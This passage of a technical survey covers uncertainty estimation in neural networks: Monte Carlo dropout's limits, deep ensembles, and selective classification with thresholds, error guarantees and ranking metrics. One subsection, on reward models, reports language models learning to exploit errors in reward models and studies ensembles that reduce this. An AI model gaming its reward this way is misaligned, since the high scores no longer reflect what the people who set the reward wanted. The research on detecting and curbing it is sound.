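Verdoja and Kyrki (2021), in *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout*, corrected and extended Osband's derivation. They consider a very simple network that adds up K weights, each switched off with probability r. It learns to predict a set of numbers with average ȳ by minimising the squared error. After training, the variance of its output across masks is

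K r(1 − r) ȳ² / (K(1 − r) + r)²

This formula includes neither the number of training examples nor the noise in the data. For K = 500 and an average of 10, the variance is 0.050 at a dropout rate of 0.2 and 0.199 at a rate of 0.5. Experiments gave similar values, and making the data much noisier changed them only slightly. The standard deviation is also proportional to ȳ, so larger predictions look more uncertain however well the data determine them.

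Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, prove a related result for any network architecture. If the dropout rate and weight penalty are fixed, duplicating the whole dataset changes neither the average loss nor, therefore, the dropout distribution. They call the result somewhat contrived, since real data do not arrive as exact copies, but it still shows that the spread of dropout predictions does not depend on the amount of evidence in the way a posterior's does.

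### Passes that share one solution

Every dropout mask acts on the same learned weights, which Gillis and Trappenberg list as a main limitation. They argue that the thinned networks are highly correlated and stay around a single solution, so the method tends to underestimate epistemic uncertainty, especially far from the training data. Separately trained networks can reach different solutions. Gal and Ghahramani call their approximation "highly multi-modal", but its many modes are combinations of active and inactive units, not separately learned solutions.

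Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019), in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, studied networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs on unchanged. They proved that when dropout applies to the hidden units but not to the inputs, the variance of the output is a convex function of the input. Along a straight line between two points, the variance therefore never exceeds the larger of its values at the two ends. A network that is confident about two clusters of data must be just as confident in the empty space between them.

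In the proof, each hidden unit contributes its squared activation, multiplied by the variance of its outgoing weight, to the output variance. A squared ReLU activation is zero on one side of a boundary and a parabola on the other, so it is convex. A sum of convex functions is convex, so the output variance is too. The result holds for any dropout rate, prior or optimiser.

Foong and colleagues also ran near-exact Bayesian inference on a network of this kind and found much higher uncertainty between the clusters than near them, so the dropout approximation caused the failure, not the network. They proved that two hidden layers are enough, in principle, for dropout to represent almost any pattern of means and variances. In their experiments, however, deeper networks could still show too little uncertainty between clusters after training.

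Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, looked for the same problem in networks with two hidden layers. They generated 15, 50 or 150 noisy points from a known curve, leaving a gap in the middle, and compared Monte Carlo dropout with a Gaussian process and with a Bayesian network whose weights they sampled from the posterior. Both Bayesian models became more uncertain inside the gap and beyond the ends of the data. The spread of the dropout predictions stayed roughly constant throughout.

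A two-dimensional test gave the same result, even though the dropout network had 10,000 training points and the Gaussian process only 500. The dropout network made large errors in the region without data, but its variance there was no higher than elsewhere. Combining dropout networks trained from different random starting points produced a pattern closer to that of the Bayesian models, but this required training several networks.

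These were small regression problems. The one-dimensional networks had 32 units per hidden layer and a fixed dropout rate of 0.15, and Djupskås and colleagues say that further experiments are needed before rejecting the method entirely. Gal and Ghahramani's carbon dioxide networks had four or five layers of 1,024 units. The spread of their predictions increased away from the data with ReLU units but stayed bounded with tanh units. Network size and design may therefore explain part of the difference, so a user cannot assume that the spread will widen on unfamiliar inputs.

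### The disputed objective

The variational derivation also has a mathematical problem. Under q, each weight is either exactly zero or exactly its learned value. A Gaussian prior gives zero probability to any exact value, so the divergence between q and the prior is infinite. Gal and Ghahramani avoid this by adding a little Gaussian noise to each value, but they acknowledge in their appendix that the divergence tends to infinity as the noise vanishes. Foong and colleagues therefore note that the dropout objective is not strictly the bound that variational inference requires.

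The diverging part does not depend on the learned weights, so it does not affect training. It does affect comparisons between models, such as the choice of a scale for the prior. *Deep Insights*, a chapter of Gal's 2016 doctoral thesis, proposes a prior over the finite set of numbers that a computer can represent. This makes the divergence finite and the objective well defined, and training proceeds as before, but q is still just as restricted.

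### Learned dropout rates

Gal accepts that a fixed dropout rate is a problem. In *Concrete Dropout* (2017), Gal, Hron and Kendall explain that a network with a fixed rate can reduce its epistemic uncertainty only by shrinking its weights, but it also needs those weights to fit the data. They therefore learn the rate during training. Gradient descent cannot directly adjust the probability of an on-or-off choice, so they replace each mask value of 0 or 1 with a number between the two, usually close to 0 or 1.

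The training objective then includes a term that pulls the rate towards 0.5. The term's weight is inversely proportional to the number of training examples, so fitting the data matters more as the dataset grows. On synthetic data, increasing the training set from 10 to 10,000 points lowered the learned rates from about 0.5 to between 0.2 and 0.4, and epistemic uncertainty also fell. A network that labels street scenes pixel by pixel was better calibrated with learned rates than with a hand-tuned rate.

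For linear regression, *Deep Insights* proves that the best dropout rate goes to zero as data grows without limit, which is necessary for the posterior to shrink. No such proof exists for deep networks, and Osband and colleagues point out that learning the rate does not guarantee a result close to exact Bayesian inference. The objective can also select a poor rate. In one experiment in *Deep Insights*, a rate of 0.5 scored better on the objective, although the network predicted new data better without dropout. With far more data, the objective was again consistent with predictive performance.

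Learning the dropout rate thus answers much of Osband's objection, but all the passes still share one solution, and the limit proved by Foong and colleagues applies at every rate. *Dropout Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks with Alpha-divergences* (Li and Gal, 2017) instead changes the measure of closeness between q and the posterior, and reports better uncertainty estimates than the standard variational version.

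Another option is to tune the dropout rate on calibration data, as *Calibration of Model Uncertainty for Dropout Variational Inference* (2020) suggests for a variant that multiplies activations by Gaussian noise. This can correct a spread of predictions that is too small overall, but one adjustment for all inputs cannot make the spread wide in a gap in the training data and narrow near the data.

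### Low cost and ranking

Monte Carlo dropout needs only one trained network, and existing networks trained with dropout can use it without retraining. The repeated passes can run in parallel. If dropout applies only before the last layer, the earlier layers need to run just once, although Gillis and Trappenberg report that this version gives only part of the benefit of dropout throughout the network. These savings make the method practical when training several networks would take too much computation. They do not affect how accurate its uncertainty estimates are.

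Dropout can also be useful without being Bayesian. *Bayesian Conformal Prediction via the Bayesian Bootstrap* (2025) interprets it as an implicit form of the bootstrap, which refits a model to many resampled versions of the data. But the paper notes that switching off units at prediction time does not fully reproduce the effect of training on different data.

When developers use the spread of the predictions only to rank cases, an overall error in its scale does no harm. The blog Live Free or Dichotomize (2017), summarising the paper *Leveraging uncertainty information from deep neural networks for disease detection*, reports that dropout uncertainty worked well in models that diagnose disease. The ranking can still fail where the spread stays flat, as it did in the gaps that Djupskås and colleagues tested, so developers also need to check the ranking on unfamiliar cases.

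## Deep ensembles: disagreement between separately trained networks

A deep ensemble is a group of networks, usually of the same design, trained separately for the same task. The average of their probabilities is the prediction, and disagreement among them is a sign that the prediction may be wrong. Training several networks takes more computation than Monte Carlo dropout, whose passes all share one set of learned weights, but separately trained networks can make different mistakes.

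### Training and averaging

Researchers had long combined networks to gain accuracy. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, proposed doing so to estimate uncertainty. The developer gives M networks different random starting weights and trains each on the whole training set, in a different random order, with a proper scoring rule such as cross-entropy as the loss. For a new input x, the ensemble's probability for label y is the plain average:

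p(y | x) = (p₁(y | x) + … + p_M(y | x)) / M

The recommended ensemble size is five networks. The networks never interact, so they can train in parallel. Training can also include inputs altered slightly to raise the loss, but this helped only on some datasets.

Many older ensemble methods train each member on its own random sample of the training data, drawn with replacement. Such a sample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that sampling this way made their ensembles worse. Random starting weights and random ordering of the data produced enough variety among the members.

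The choice of loss matters because disagreement alone does not capture noise in the data. In one test, five networks learned a curve from 20 noisy points. When each network predicted only a value, the spread of the five values measured uncertainty poorly. The estimates improved when each also predicted a variance. The ensemble's total variance is then the average of the predicted variances plus the variance of the predicted values, which parallels the entropy split in the previous section.

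Most of the benefit comes from the first few networks. On ImageNet, the error rate fell from 22.2% with one network to 19.1% with five and 18.7% with ten. Log loss fell from 0.96 to 0.81 and then to 0.79.

### The ten cases with three networks

Suppose three networks score the ten cases from the first section. In nine cases, all three give the probabilities in the original table. In case 5, the confident mistake, they differ:

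| Case 5 | First label | Second label (true) | Third label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Network 2 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Network 3 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| Average | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.04 |

The ensemble still gives the wrong answer, but its confidence drops to 0.60, below the 0.75 for cases 6 to 10. The four answers still at 0.95 are all correct, so a user who relied only on answers above 0.9 would now see no errors instead of one in five.

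Recalibrating network 1 could not have set case 5 apart, because the network gave cases 1 to 5 identical probabilities. Any correction based on those probabilities must give all five the same new score. Temperature scaling, for example, lowered all five to 0.83. The information that distinguishes case 5 comes only from the other two networks.

Networks 2 and 3 both predict the correct label, so a majority vote would have corrected the answer. The average is still wrong because network 1 is so confident. Cases 9 and 10 stay wrong at 0.75 because all three networks make the same mistakes there. The ECE is 0.155, as it was in the dropout example.

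### Why separate runs disagree

The example assumes that separately trained networks differ on a confident mistake, which depends on the solutions that training finds. The loss landscape is the training loss as a function of the network's weights, and its valleys are the weights that fit the training data well. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) proposed in *Deep Ensembles* that separate runs end in different valleys. Networks from different valleys fit the training data about equally well but classify new inputs differently. Dropout and similar methods explore the area around a single valley.

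To test this, Fort and colleagues trained three kinds of image classifier on CIFAR-10 from several random starts and counted how often two networks chose different labels. Networks saved at different points of one run mostly agreed. Final networks from different starts disagreed much more, and their weight vectors were almost at right angles to each other. They also varied the weights around one trained network in four ways, including dropout. The predictions stayed close to those of the original network, even when the weights moved far from it. At a given accuracy, networks from separate runs disagreed more than networks produced by any of these variations, and the gap was larger for harder datasets and stronger networks.

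Networks from separate training runs also disagreed more on unfamiliar images. When the CIFAR-10 networks classified photographs of house numbers, a measure of their disagreement averaged 0.384 for separate runs, 0.153 for networks from within one run, and 0.034 for networks sampled around a single solution by the simplest method. This disagreement matters because averaging the members' predictions does not lower their confidence when they all make the same confident mistake.

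Separately trained networks still make many of the same errors. Two networks with 90% accuracy on ten classes would choose different labels for about 19% of images if their errors were unrelated. Fort and colleagues found that real pairs disagree less than such a calculation predicts.

### Rival or form of Bayesian averaging

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues presented ensembles as a non-Bayesian method. Bayesian averaging assumes that one setting of the weights is correct and uses many only because the data have not yet identified it. An ensemble, in their view, combines models into a more powerful model, which can help when no single model is correct.

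Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, argued that deep ensembles are a good way to approximate Bayesian averaging. The members share an architecture and a training objective, so they should converge on one explanation as data accumulate, as in Bayesian averaging. The Bayesian integral is best estimated from networks that predict differently, since a second network that predicts the same as the first adds almost nothing to the estimate.

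Wilson and Izmailov tested this on a small regression problem where a computationally intensive sampling method could compute the Bayesian average almost exactly. An ensemble of 50 networks came closer to that average than a standard variational approximation, which was overconfident between clusters of data. They also proposed MultiSWAG, which samples extra networks around each separately trained solution. It needs no more training than an ordinary ensemble, but prediction takes longer. On heavily blurred images, it clearly outperformed an ordinary ensemble.

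Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang (2025) proved in *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* that ensembles perform exact Bayesian averaging if the prior is learned from the data. Suppose the prior gives equal weight to M networks, all of which fit the training data as well as possible. Bayes' rule multiplies each weight by the network's likelihood, the probability it gives to the training labels. The likelihood is the same for all M networks, so the posterior equals the prior and the plain average of their predictions is the exact Bayesian prediction.

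This is a weak justification. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues acknowledge that such a prior may be too strong, because it makes the inference trivial. Their theorem also holds for a prior that puts all its weight on one best-fitting network, so it cannot explain why five networks are better than one. With a fixed prior, the link between ensembles and Bayesian inference is looser. *A Rigorous Link between Deep Ensembles and (Variational) Bayesian Methods* (Wild, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2023) describes both approaches within one mathematical framework. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues take this analysis to mean that an ensemble is Bayesian only if its members train jointly, with an added term that encourages diversity.

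A more practical dispute is over what the disagreement measures. A trained network depends on both the sample of data and the random choices made during training, and ensembles vary only the random choices. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) reports that in its experiments these choices appeared to account for most of the epistemic uncertainty, and offers this as an explanation of why ensembles work.

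Young draws the opposite conclusion from the same dependence on training. If the training objective allows only one solution, disagreement vanishes with enough training, however much the data leave unknown. In the two-region problem from the first section, the networks could all make the same predictions about a region with no training examples. If the objective allows many solutions, the disagreement reflects the random starting weights, and its size depends on a training setting. Practical ensembles fall between these extremes. A developer therefore cannot treat the size of the disagreement as a direct measure of ignorance, and needs labelled cases to check whether disagreement is higher for errors.

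### Cheaper ensembles

An ensemble of five networks takes about five times as much computation to train and run as a single network, and five times the memory. Some variants need less because their members share weights or a training run.

| Variant | How it produces several predictions | What the members share |
|---|---|---|
| BatchEnsemble | Rescales the rows and columns of one weight matrix differently for each member | Almost all weights |
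| Snapshot ensemble | Raises and lowers the learning rate in cycles and saves a network after each cycle | One starting point and one run |
| Checkpoint ensemble | Saves networks at intermediate points of an ordinary run | One starting point and one run |
| Last-layer heads | Trains several output layers on top of one network | All the earlier layers |

BatchEnsemble mainly saves memory. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, and each member adds only 2,000 numbers, one for each input and output. Snapshots and checkpoints save training time, but the developer still has to store and run several full networks. Last-layer heads need the least computation at prediction time because the shared layers run only once.

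These alternatives to separate training reduce diversity. In their survey, Gillis and Trappenberg conclude that methods whose members reach different valleys consistently give the strongest uncertainty estimates. Fort and colleagues tested a sampling method that, like snapshots, cycles the learning rate within a single run. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, its networks were significantly less diverse than separately trained ones. Last-layer heads have a more basic limit. If the shared layers discard the detail that separates two classes, no head can recover it, and all the heads may agree on the wrong label.

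Less diversity may be enough to find doubtful cases. Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, built a selective classifier from the checkpoints of one run and found that it kept much of a deep ensemble's effectiveness without the extra training. Disagreement between checkpoints reveals predictions that are unstable around one solution, but not alternative solutions that the run never approached.

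A developer can also train one small network to imitate the ensemble, which Lakshminarayanan and colleagues suggest when memory is limited. If the small network learns only the averaged probabilities, its output no longer shows how much the ensemble's networks disagreed.

### One larger network instead

One alternative to an ensemble is a single larger network that uses the same amount of computation. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks with one wider network on CIFAR-10. The ensemble and the wider network both had a Brier score of 0.084 on the usual test images and 0.210 on a newer, harder set. They also improved on a single ResNet-18 for largely the same images, with a correlation between the two improvements of 0.81 on the usual images and 0.76 on the newer ones.

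An ensemble's Brier score equals the average score of its members minus the variance of their predictions. In case 5 above, the three networks have an average Brier score of 0.88 over all three labels, the variance is 0.11, and the ensemble scores 0.77. Disagreement on an input, measured by this variance, is therefore equal to the gain from averaging. Since the larger network gained on much the same inputs, Abe and colleagues conclude that disagreement also predicts where a bigger model would help.

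They then tested whether disagreement gives a separate warning about unfamiliar data. Disagreement rises on unfamiliar images, but so does each member's own uncertainty. Among images on which the individual members were equally uncertain, disagreement was almost the same for familiar and unfamiliar ones in all 13 ensembles tested. Exact Bayesian inference, by contrast, gave higher variance on unfamiliar data even after a similar adjustment. The result is strong evidence against treating an ensemble's disagreement as a clean measure of epistemic uncertainty.

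This evidence is weaker as a reason to stop using ensembles. With a correlation of 0.81, some images still benefit from only one of the two approaches. Abe and colleagues also note that training a single network to match an ensemble is not always straightforward, whereas training more copies of the same network and combining them reliably improves on it. They found no reason beyond such practical considerations to prefer the ensemble.

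### When the members agree too much

Kirsch (2024) found in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* that disagreement between ensemble members can shrink towards zero as the members grow larger. He calls this epistemic uncertainty collapse.

Disagreement between ensemble members shrinks when each member is itself an ensemble. Kirsch trained 24 networks on CIFAR-10 and divided them into groups, from 24 groups of one to two groups of twelve. As the groups grew, their average predictions disagreed less, because averaging cancels out much of the difference between individual networks. With twelve independent networks in each group, the variance between the averages is one-twelfth of the variance between single networks, even though the single networks disagree as much as before. Disagreement between groups also became a somewhat less reliable way to detect photographs of house numbers.

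Kirsch suspects that a wide network does something similar internally by averaging over many units. In small networks trained on handwritten digits, disagreement between ten members fell as the networks became wider, while accuracy barely changed. Disagreement also fell on pictures of clothing, which the networks had not been trained on. He also learned ten masks for the widest network, each keeping a different subset of its weights. The ten resulting sub-networks disagreed almost as much as ten separately trained networks of full width.

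The evidence for harm is mixed. In the digit experiment, the wider ensembles were slightly better at telling digits from clothing, even though their members disagreed less. Detection depends on how inputs rank by disagreement, so it can still work if disagreement shrinks on all inputs but remains higher on the unfamiliar ones. However, Kirsch cites another study in which wider networks trained on CIFAR-10 became much worse at detection. He also says his experiments do not prove that internal averaging is the cause.

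*Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) gives a clear example of harmful agreement in networks that process connected data, such as readings from linked traffic sensors. Separately trained members converged to very similar predictions. On shifted data, where errors increased, the ensemble improved log loss by less than 3%. On a traffic dataset, a Gaussian process with much higher epistemic uncertainty achieved a better log loss, so the ensemble's close agreement understated the uncertainty.

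### Shared errors in reward models

Shared errors do more damage when another system searches for them. Developers often train language models with a reward model, a network that learns from human preferences to score answers. The language model learns to produce high-scoring answers, some of which score well only because of errors in the reward model.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained several reward models and tested two ways of combining their scores. One rule used the lowest score, and the other used the average but reduced it when the models disagreed. An answer that only one model overrated therefore gained little, and both rules reduced the exploitation of errors in the reward models.

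*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) also found that ensembles reduced exploitation, but some remained because all the reward models made similar errors. If three models each overrate a padded answer by two points, the lowest score is also two points too high and there is no disagreement to penalise. Ensembles worked better when their members were pretrained separately than when they shared a pretrained network and differed only in fine-tuning. This fits the findings on ensembles that need less compute, where members that share more of their training have less chance to differ.

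*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) measures how much error language models share when they predict text. It divides the loss that a better model could avoid into a visible part, which averaging an ensemble removes, and an invisible part, which remains. Both parts shrink as the models grow, so disagreement falls with size, as Kirsch feared. But the visible part shrinks more slowly, so disagreement reveals a growing share of the avoidable loss. The results are also more favourable to ensembles than those of Abe and colleagues, because with total parameters and data fixed, an ensemble becomes competitive with a single larger model at larger scales.

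## Selective classification: answering only when confidence is high enough

A low confidence score prevents an error only if somebody acts on it. A selective classifier abstains when its confidence is too low, and the case goes to a person or another system. It consists of an ordinary classifier and a rule for abstaining, usually a threshold on the confidence score. The score can come from a single network, dropout or an ensemble.

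Its performance comes down to two numbers. The answer rate is the share of cases it answers, and the selective risk is the error rate among those cases. If g(x) is 1 when the classifier answers input x and 0 when it abstains, and error(x) is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, then

answer rate = E[g(x)]

selective risk = E[error(x) × g(x)] / E[g(x)]

The literature on abstention usually calls the answer rate "coverage", a word with a different meaning for prediction sets.

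For the ten cases from the first section, a threshold of 0.9 accepts the five answers with a score of 0.95, one of which is wrong, so the answer rate is 50% and the selective risk is 20%. With a threshold of 0.7, the classifier answers all ten cases and the selective risk is 30%. A risk curve plots the selective risk against the answer rate as the threshold falls. The original scores give only these two points on the curve. The ensemble's scores, which rank case 5 last, give a selective risk of 0% at an answer rate of 40%, 22% at 90% and 30% at 100%.

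Raising the threshold does not always lower the selective risk. If case 5 had the highest score, a threshold that accepted only that case would give a selective risk of 100%.

### Chow's rule

The best threshold depends on how much an error costs compared with a referral. Suppose a right answer costs nothing, an error costs 1 and a referral costs d, which is less than 1. If an answer has probability p of being right, giving it has an expected cost of 1 − p, while referring the case costs d. Answering is at least as good when 1 − p ≤ d, which means

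p ≥ 1 − d

*Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) credits this rule to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow, who had studied the problem in the 1950s for machines that recognise printed characters.

With d = 0.3, the classifier should answer when its chance of being right is at least 0.7. All ten original scores are above 0.7, so the classifier answers every case and makes three errors. Calibration changes the scores to 0.80 and 0.60, so the classifier answers five cases and refers five. The table also shows the ensemble, both with its original scores and after histogram binning has replaced each score with the observed accuracy.

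| Scores | Answered | Errors | Referred | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network, original | 10 | 3 | 0 | 3.0 |
| One network, corrected | 5 | 1 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Ensemble, original | 9 | 2 | 1 | 2.3 |
| Ensemble, corrected | 4 | 0 | 6 | 1.8 |
| Every right answer above 0.7, every wrong one below | 7 | 0 | 3 | 0.9 |

Calibration lowers the single network's total cost without changing the order of the cases. A developer who knew that d was 0.3 could have achieved the same cost by raising the threshold on the original scores to 0.9. With calibrated scores, however, a threshold of 1 − d remains right when the referral cost d changes. If d rises to 0.45, the threshold falls to 0.55 and the classifier answers all ten cases, for a total cost of 3.0, compared with 3.25 for referring the last five.

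The ensemble reduces the loss more because it ranks case 5 below the others. Most of the remaining loss comes from cases 6 to 10, where right and wrong answers have the same score.

### Guaranteeing an error limit

Chow's rule requires the developer to decide how bad an error is relative to a referral, which can be hard to judge. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) instead let the developer choose a limit on the selective risk and a small probability δ of exceeding it. Their method then looks for a threshold that meets the limit while answering as many cases as possible. They give the example of a self-driving system that hands control back to the driver.

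A low error rate on the calibration data may be due to luck, so the method works with an upper bound. If the classifier answers n calibration examples and gets k of them wrong, the bound b is the solution of

Σ C(n, j) b^j (1 − b)^(n−j) = δ, summed over j from 0 to k

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j examples out of n. The left side is the probability of seeing k errors or fewer when the true error rate is b. If the true rate were higher than b, so few errors would occur with a probability below δ.

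With no errors in 300 answered cases and δ = 0.05, the equation becomes (1 − b)^300 = 0.05, which gives b = 0.00994. So the developer can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. A single error would raise the bound to 1.6%. In the ten-case example, one error in five answers gives a bound of 66%, which is too high to be a useful guarantee.

The search first sorts the calibration examples by confidence and tries the middle score as the threshold. If the bound is below the developer's limit, the next threshold is lower, so that the classifier answers more cases. Otherwise it is higher. Each step halves the remaining range, so 5,000 examples need 13 steps. Any of the 13 bounds could fail by chance, so each uses δ/13 instead of δ, which raises the bound for 300 error-free answers from 1.0% to 1.8%.

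Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the method with the maximum softmax probability as the score and δ = 0.001. They used about 5,000 calibration images for each CIFAR dataset and 25,000 for ImageNet. In the top-5 task, an answer counts as right if the true label is among the five most probable.

| Network and task | Error limit | Error rate on answered test images | Answer rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 1% | 0.9% | 78.6% |
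| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 5% | 4.1% | 44.5% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet top-1 | 2% | 1.6% | 25.9% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet top-1 | 5% | 4.7% | 48.8% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet top-5 | 2% | 1.9% | 59.4% |

The error rate on separate test images stayed within the limit in every row, and the bounds were tight enough that the network declined few images unnecessarily. But a strict limit on a hard task left most images unanswered. With top-1 error limited to 2% on ImageNet, the network declined about three images in four.

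The guarantee holds for any confidence score, because a poor score leads only to fewer answers or to a bound far from the limit. But it requires new cases to come from the same distribution as the calibration data, and it covers only the average over all answered cases, so the error rate for a particular kind of case can be much higher.

A stronger guarantee is possible under much stricter assumptions. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) traces the theory to El-Yaniv and Wiener, who in 2010 studied problems with noise-free labels and a finite list of candidate classifiers. If one candidate is always right, a system that answers only when all the candidates that fit the training data agree makes no errors, and its answer rate approaches 100% as the training data grow. Neural networks rarely meet these conditions, since real labels contain noise and many networks that fit the training data are wrong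 on other inputs.

*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the statistical guarantee to cases where a higher threshold can increase the selective risk. It replaces a limit of α on the selective risk with an equivalent limit of α on the average loss, where the loss is 0 for a right answer, 1 for an error and α for an abstention. This average loss is Chow's cost with d = α, so the limit also means that using the classifier gives an average loss no higher than referring every case.

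*Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) presents a method that guarantees separate limits on the rates of two kinds of error at once, such as missed illnesses and false alarms. The guarantee still holds if the illness becomes more or less common, provided that the distribution of patient data within the ill and healthy groups stays the same.

### Networks trained to abstain

A threshold is added after training, so the network has learned to classify every case, including those it will later decline. Several methods instead train the network to classify and abstain at the same time. *SelectiveNet* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2019) adds an output that decides whether to answer. Training minimises the average loss on the examples the network answers, plus a penalty if the answer rate falls below a target. Without the penalty, the network could keep its loss low by answering only a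 few easy examples. In the paper's experiments, SelectiveNet had a better risk curve than earlier methods, but the developer has to choose a target answer rate before training.

Deep Gamblers, which Liu and colleagues proposed in the same year, treats classification as a bet. The network divides a stake of 1 between the labels and a reserve. The part on the true label pays o times its value, the reserve keeps its value, and the rest is lost. The training loss is minus the logarithm of what remains:

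loss = −log(o × p_true + p_reserve)

Moving a little of the stake from the reserve to a label raises the expected logarithm only if that label's probability is above 1/o. With o = 1/0.7, or about 1.43, the best strategy is to keep everything in reserve when no label has a probability above 0.7. Chow's rule gives the same threshold for d = 0.3. In use, the classifier abstains when the reserve is large.

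Self-adaptive training, which Huang and colleagues introduced in 2020, changes the target for each example during training. It keeps a running average of the network's predictions for the example, starting from the given label. If the average gives that label only 0.6, the remaining 0.4 of the target goes to an extra "abstain" output. The network therefore learns to abstain on examples whose labels it has found hard to predict, some of which are mislabelled.

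These methods change both the abstention rule and the trained classifier, so either could explain their better results. In *Towards Better Selective Classification* (2023), Feng and colleagues separated the two effects by keeping the trained networks but ranking cases by the ordinary classification scores instead of the special selection outputs. This worked better at every answer rate they tested. They concluded that the earlier methods had done well because their training produced classifiers that generalised better. A developer may therefore benefit from self-adaptive training while still using the plain top probability to decide when to abstain.

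### Perfect ordering and the metrics built on it

A risk curve is easier to judge against the best curve possible for the same classifier. Suppose a classifier has an accuracy of a when it answers everything. With perfect ordering, all its right answers come before all its wrong ones. At an answer rate of c, the accuracy among answered cases would be

1 if c ≤ a, and a / c if c > a

Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, call the shortfall from this bound the selective classification gap. For the ten cases, a is 0.7. At an answer rate of 50%, the bound is 100% but the original scores give 80%, so the gap is 20 percentage points. The ensemble reaches the bound at an answer rate of 90%, where seven of its nine answers are right.

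Researchers often reduce the curve to one number. The area under the risk curve (AURC) is the average selective risk over all answer rates. Excess AURC subtracts the area that perfect ordering would give, so it equals the average gap between the two curves. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. AUGRC, the area under the generalised risk curve, replaces selective risk with the share of all cases, including declined ones, that the classifier answered wrongly.

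The table shows these metrics for the ten cases, with averages taken over answer rates of 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%, and tied cases placed in random order. Lower values are better for every metric except AUROC.

| Scores | AURC | Excess AURC | AUROC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 for every case | 0.300 | 0.235 | 0.50 | 0.165 |
| One network, original or corrected | 0.235 | 0.171 | 0.62 | 0.140 |
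| Ensemble | 0.111 | 0.046 | 0.86 | 0.090 |
| Perfect ordering | 0.065 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.060 |

All four metrics put these scores in the same order, but their orderings can differ, especially when the classifiers differ in accuracy. AURC depends on accuracy as well as ranking. A classifier that is right 95% of the time has an AURC of 0.05 even if its scores are random, while one that is right 60% of the time has an AURC of about 0.09 even with perfect ordering. AUROC rates the less accurate classifier higher because it measures only the ranking.

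Excess AURC only partly removes the advantage of higher accuracy. With random scores and many cases, it equals −a ln a, where a is the accuracy, which gives about 0.05 at 95% accuracy and 0.25 at 70%. A less accurate classifier has more errors that can be ranked wrongly, so its excess AURC can be larger even if it ranks answers equally well.

AURC also gives great weight to the most confident errors. When the classifier answers only one case and gets it wrong, the selective risk is 100%, and the same error still counts at every higher answer rate. In a list of ten cases ranked from most to least confident, an error in first place adds 29 times as much to AURC as one in last place. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) argues that AURC does not combine the risks at individual thresholds into a meaningful overall score, and proposes AUGRC instead.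 AUGRC measures how many undetected errors reach users, averaged over thresholds, and an error in first place adds only ten times as much to it as one in last place. For a fixed accuracy, AUGRC always ranks confidence scores in the same order as AUROC, but AURC may not. With two errors in ten cases, for example, AUROC and AUGRC are better when the errors are in first and last place than when they are in fourth and sixth, while AURC is worse.

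None of these averages replaces the risk curve when the developer knows the answer rate or error limit in advance. If a hospital can refer only 10% of its cases, the model must answer the other 90%, so a low selective risk at an answer rate of 30% is of no use to the hospital.

### Why classifiers fall short of the bound

Rabanser and Papernot trace the gap to five sources and prove an upper bound of the form

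gap ≤ noise + capacity + ranking + sampling + training and shift

| Term | What it measures | What can reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | How often even the best possible classifier would be wrong on the answered cases | Cleaner or repeated labels |
| Capacity | How much worse the network is than that best classifier | A larger network, or training it to imitate a stronger one |
| Ranking | Accuracy lost by answering the wrong cases | Ensembles, or scores that use the network's internal features |
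| Sampling | Chance variation in a finite test set | More labelled examples |
| Training and shift | Incomplete training, and new data that differ from the training data | Better optimisation, or adaptation to the new data |

The ranking term compares the cases that the classifier answers with the same number of cases where its true chance of being right is highest. It is the difference between the two groups' average chances of being right. The sampling term shrinks with the square root of the number of test examples, so halving it takes four times as many examples.

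The noise term matters because a perfect ordering requires knowing which answers will turn out to be right. Suppose cases 1 to 5 each had an 80% chance of a right answer, cases 6 to 10 each had a 60% chance, and the outcomes were otherwise random. The best possible confidence score would select the first five, with no ranking error, but their expected accuracy of 80% would still be 20 points below the bound.

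The five terms overlap, so they do not add up to the measured gap. If the scores had wrongly put cases 6 to 10 first, the accuracy at a 50% answer rate would be 60% and the gap 40 points, but the noise term would be 40 points and the ranking term another 20. Rabanser and Papernot acknowledge that the terms can interact, which makes it hard to assign the gap to a single cause. For example, a larger network often improves both capacity and ranking. The split is more useful as a list of things to check than as an exact account of the gap.

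Calibration usually has little effect on the ranking term because it barely changes the order of the cases. Rabanser and Papernot advise against histogram binning or vector scaling for abstention, citing evidence that both lower AUROC.

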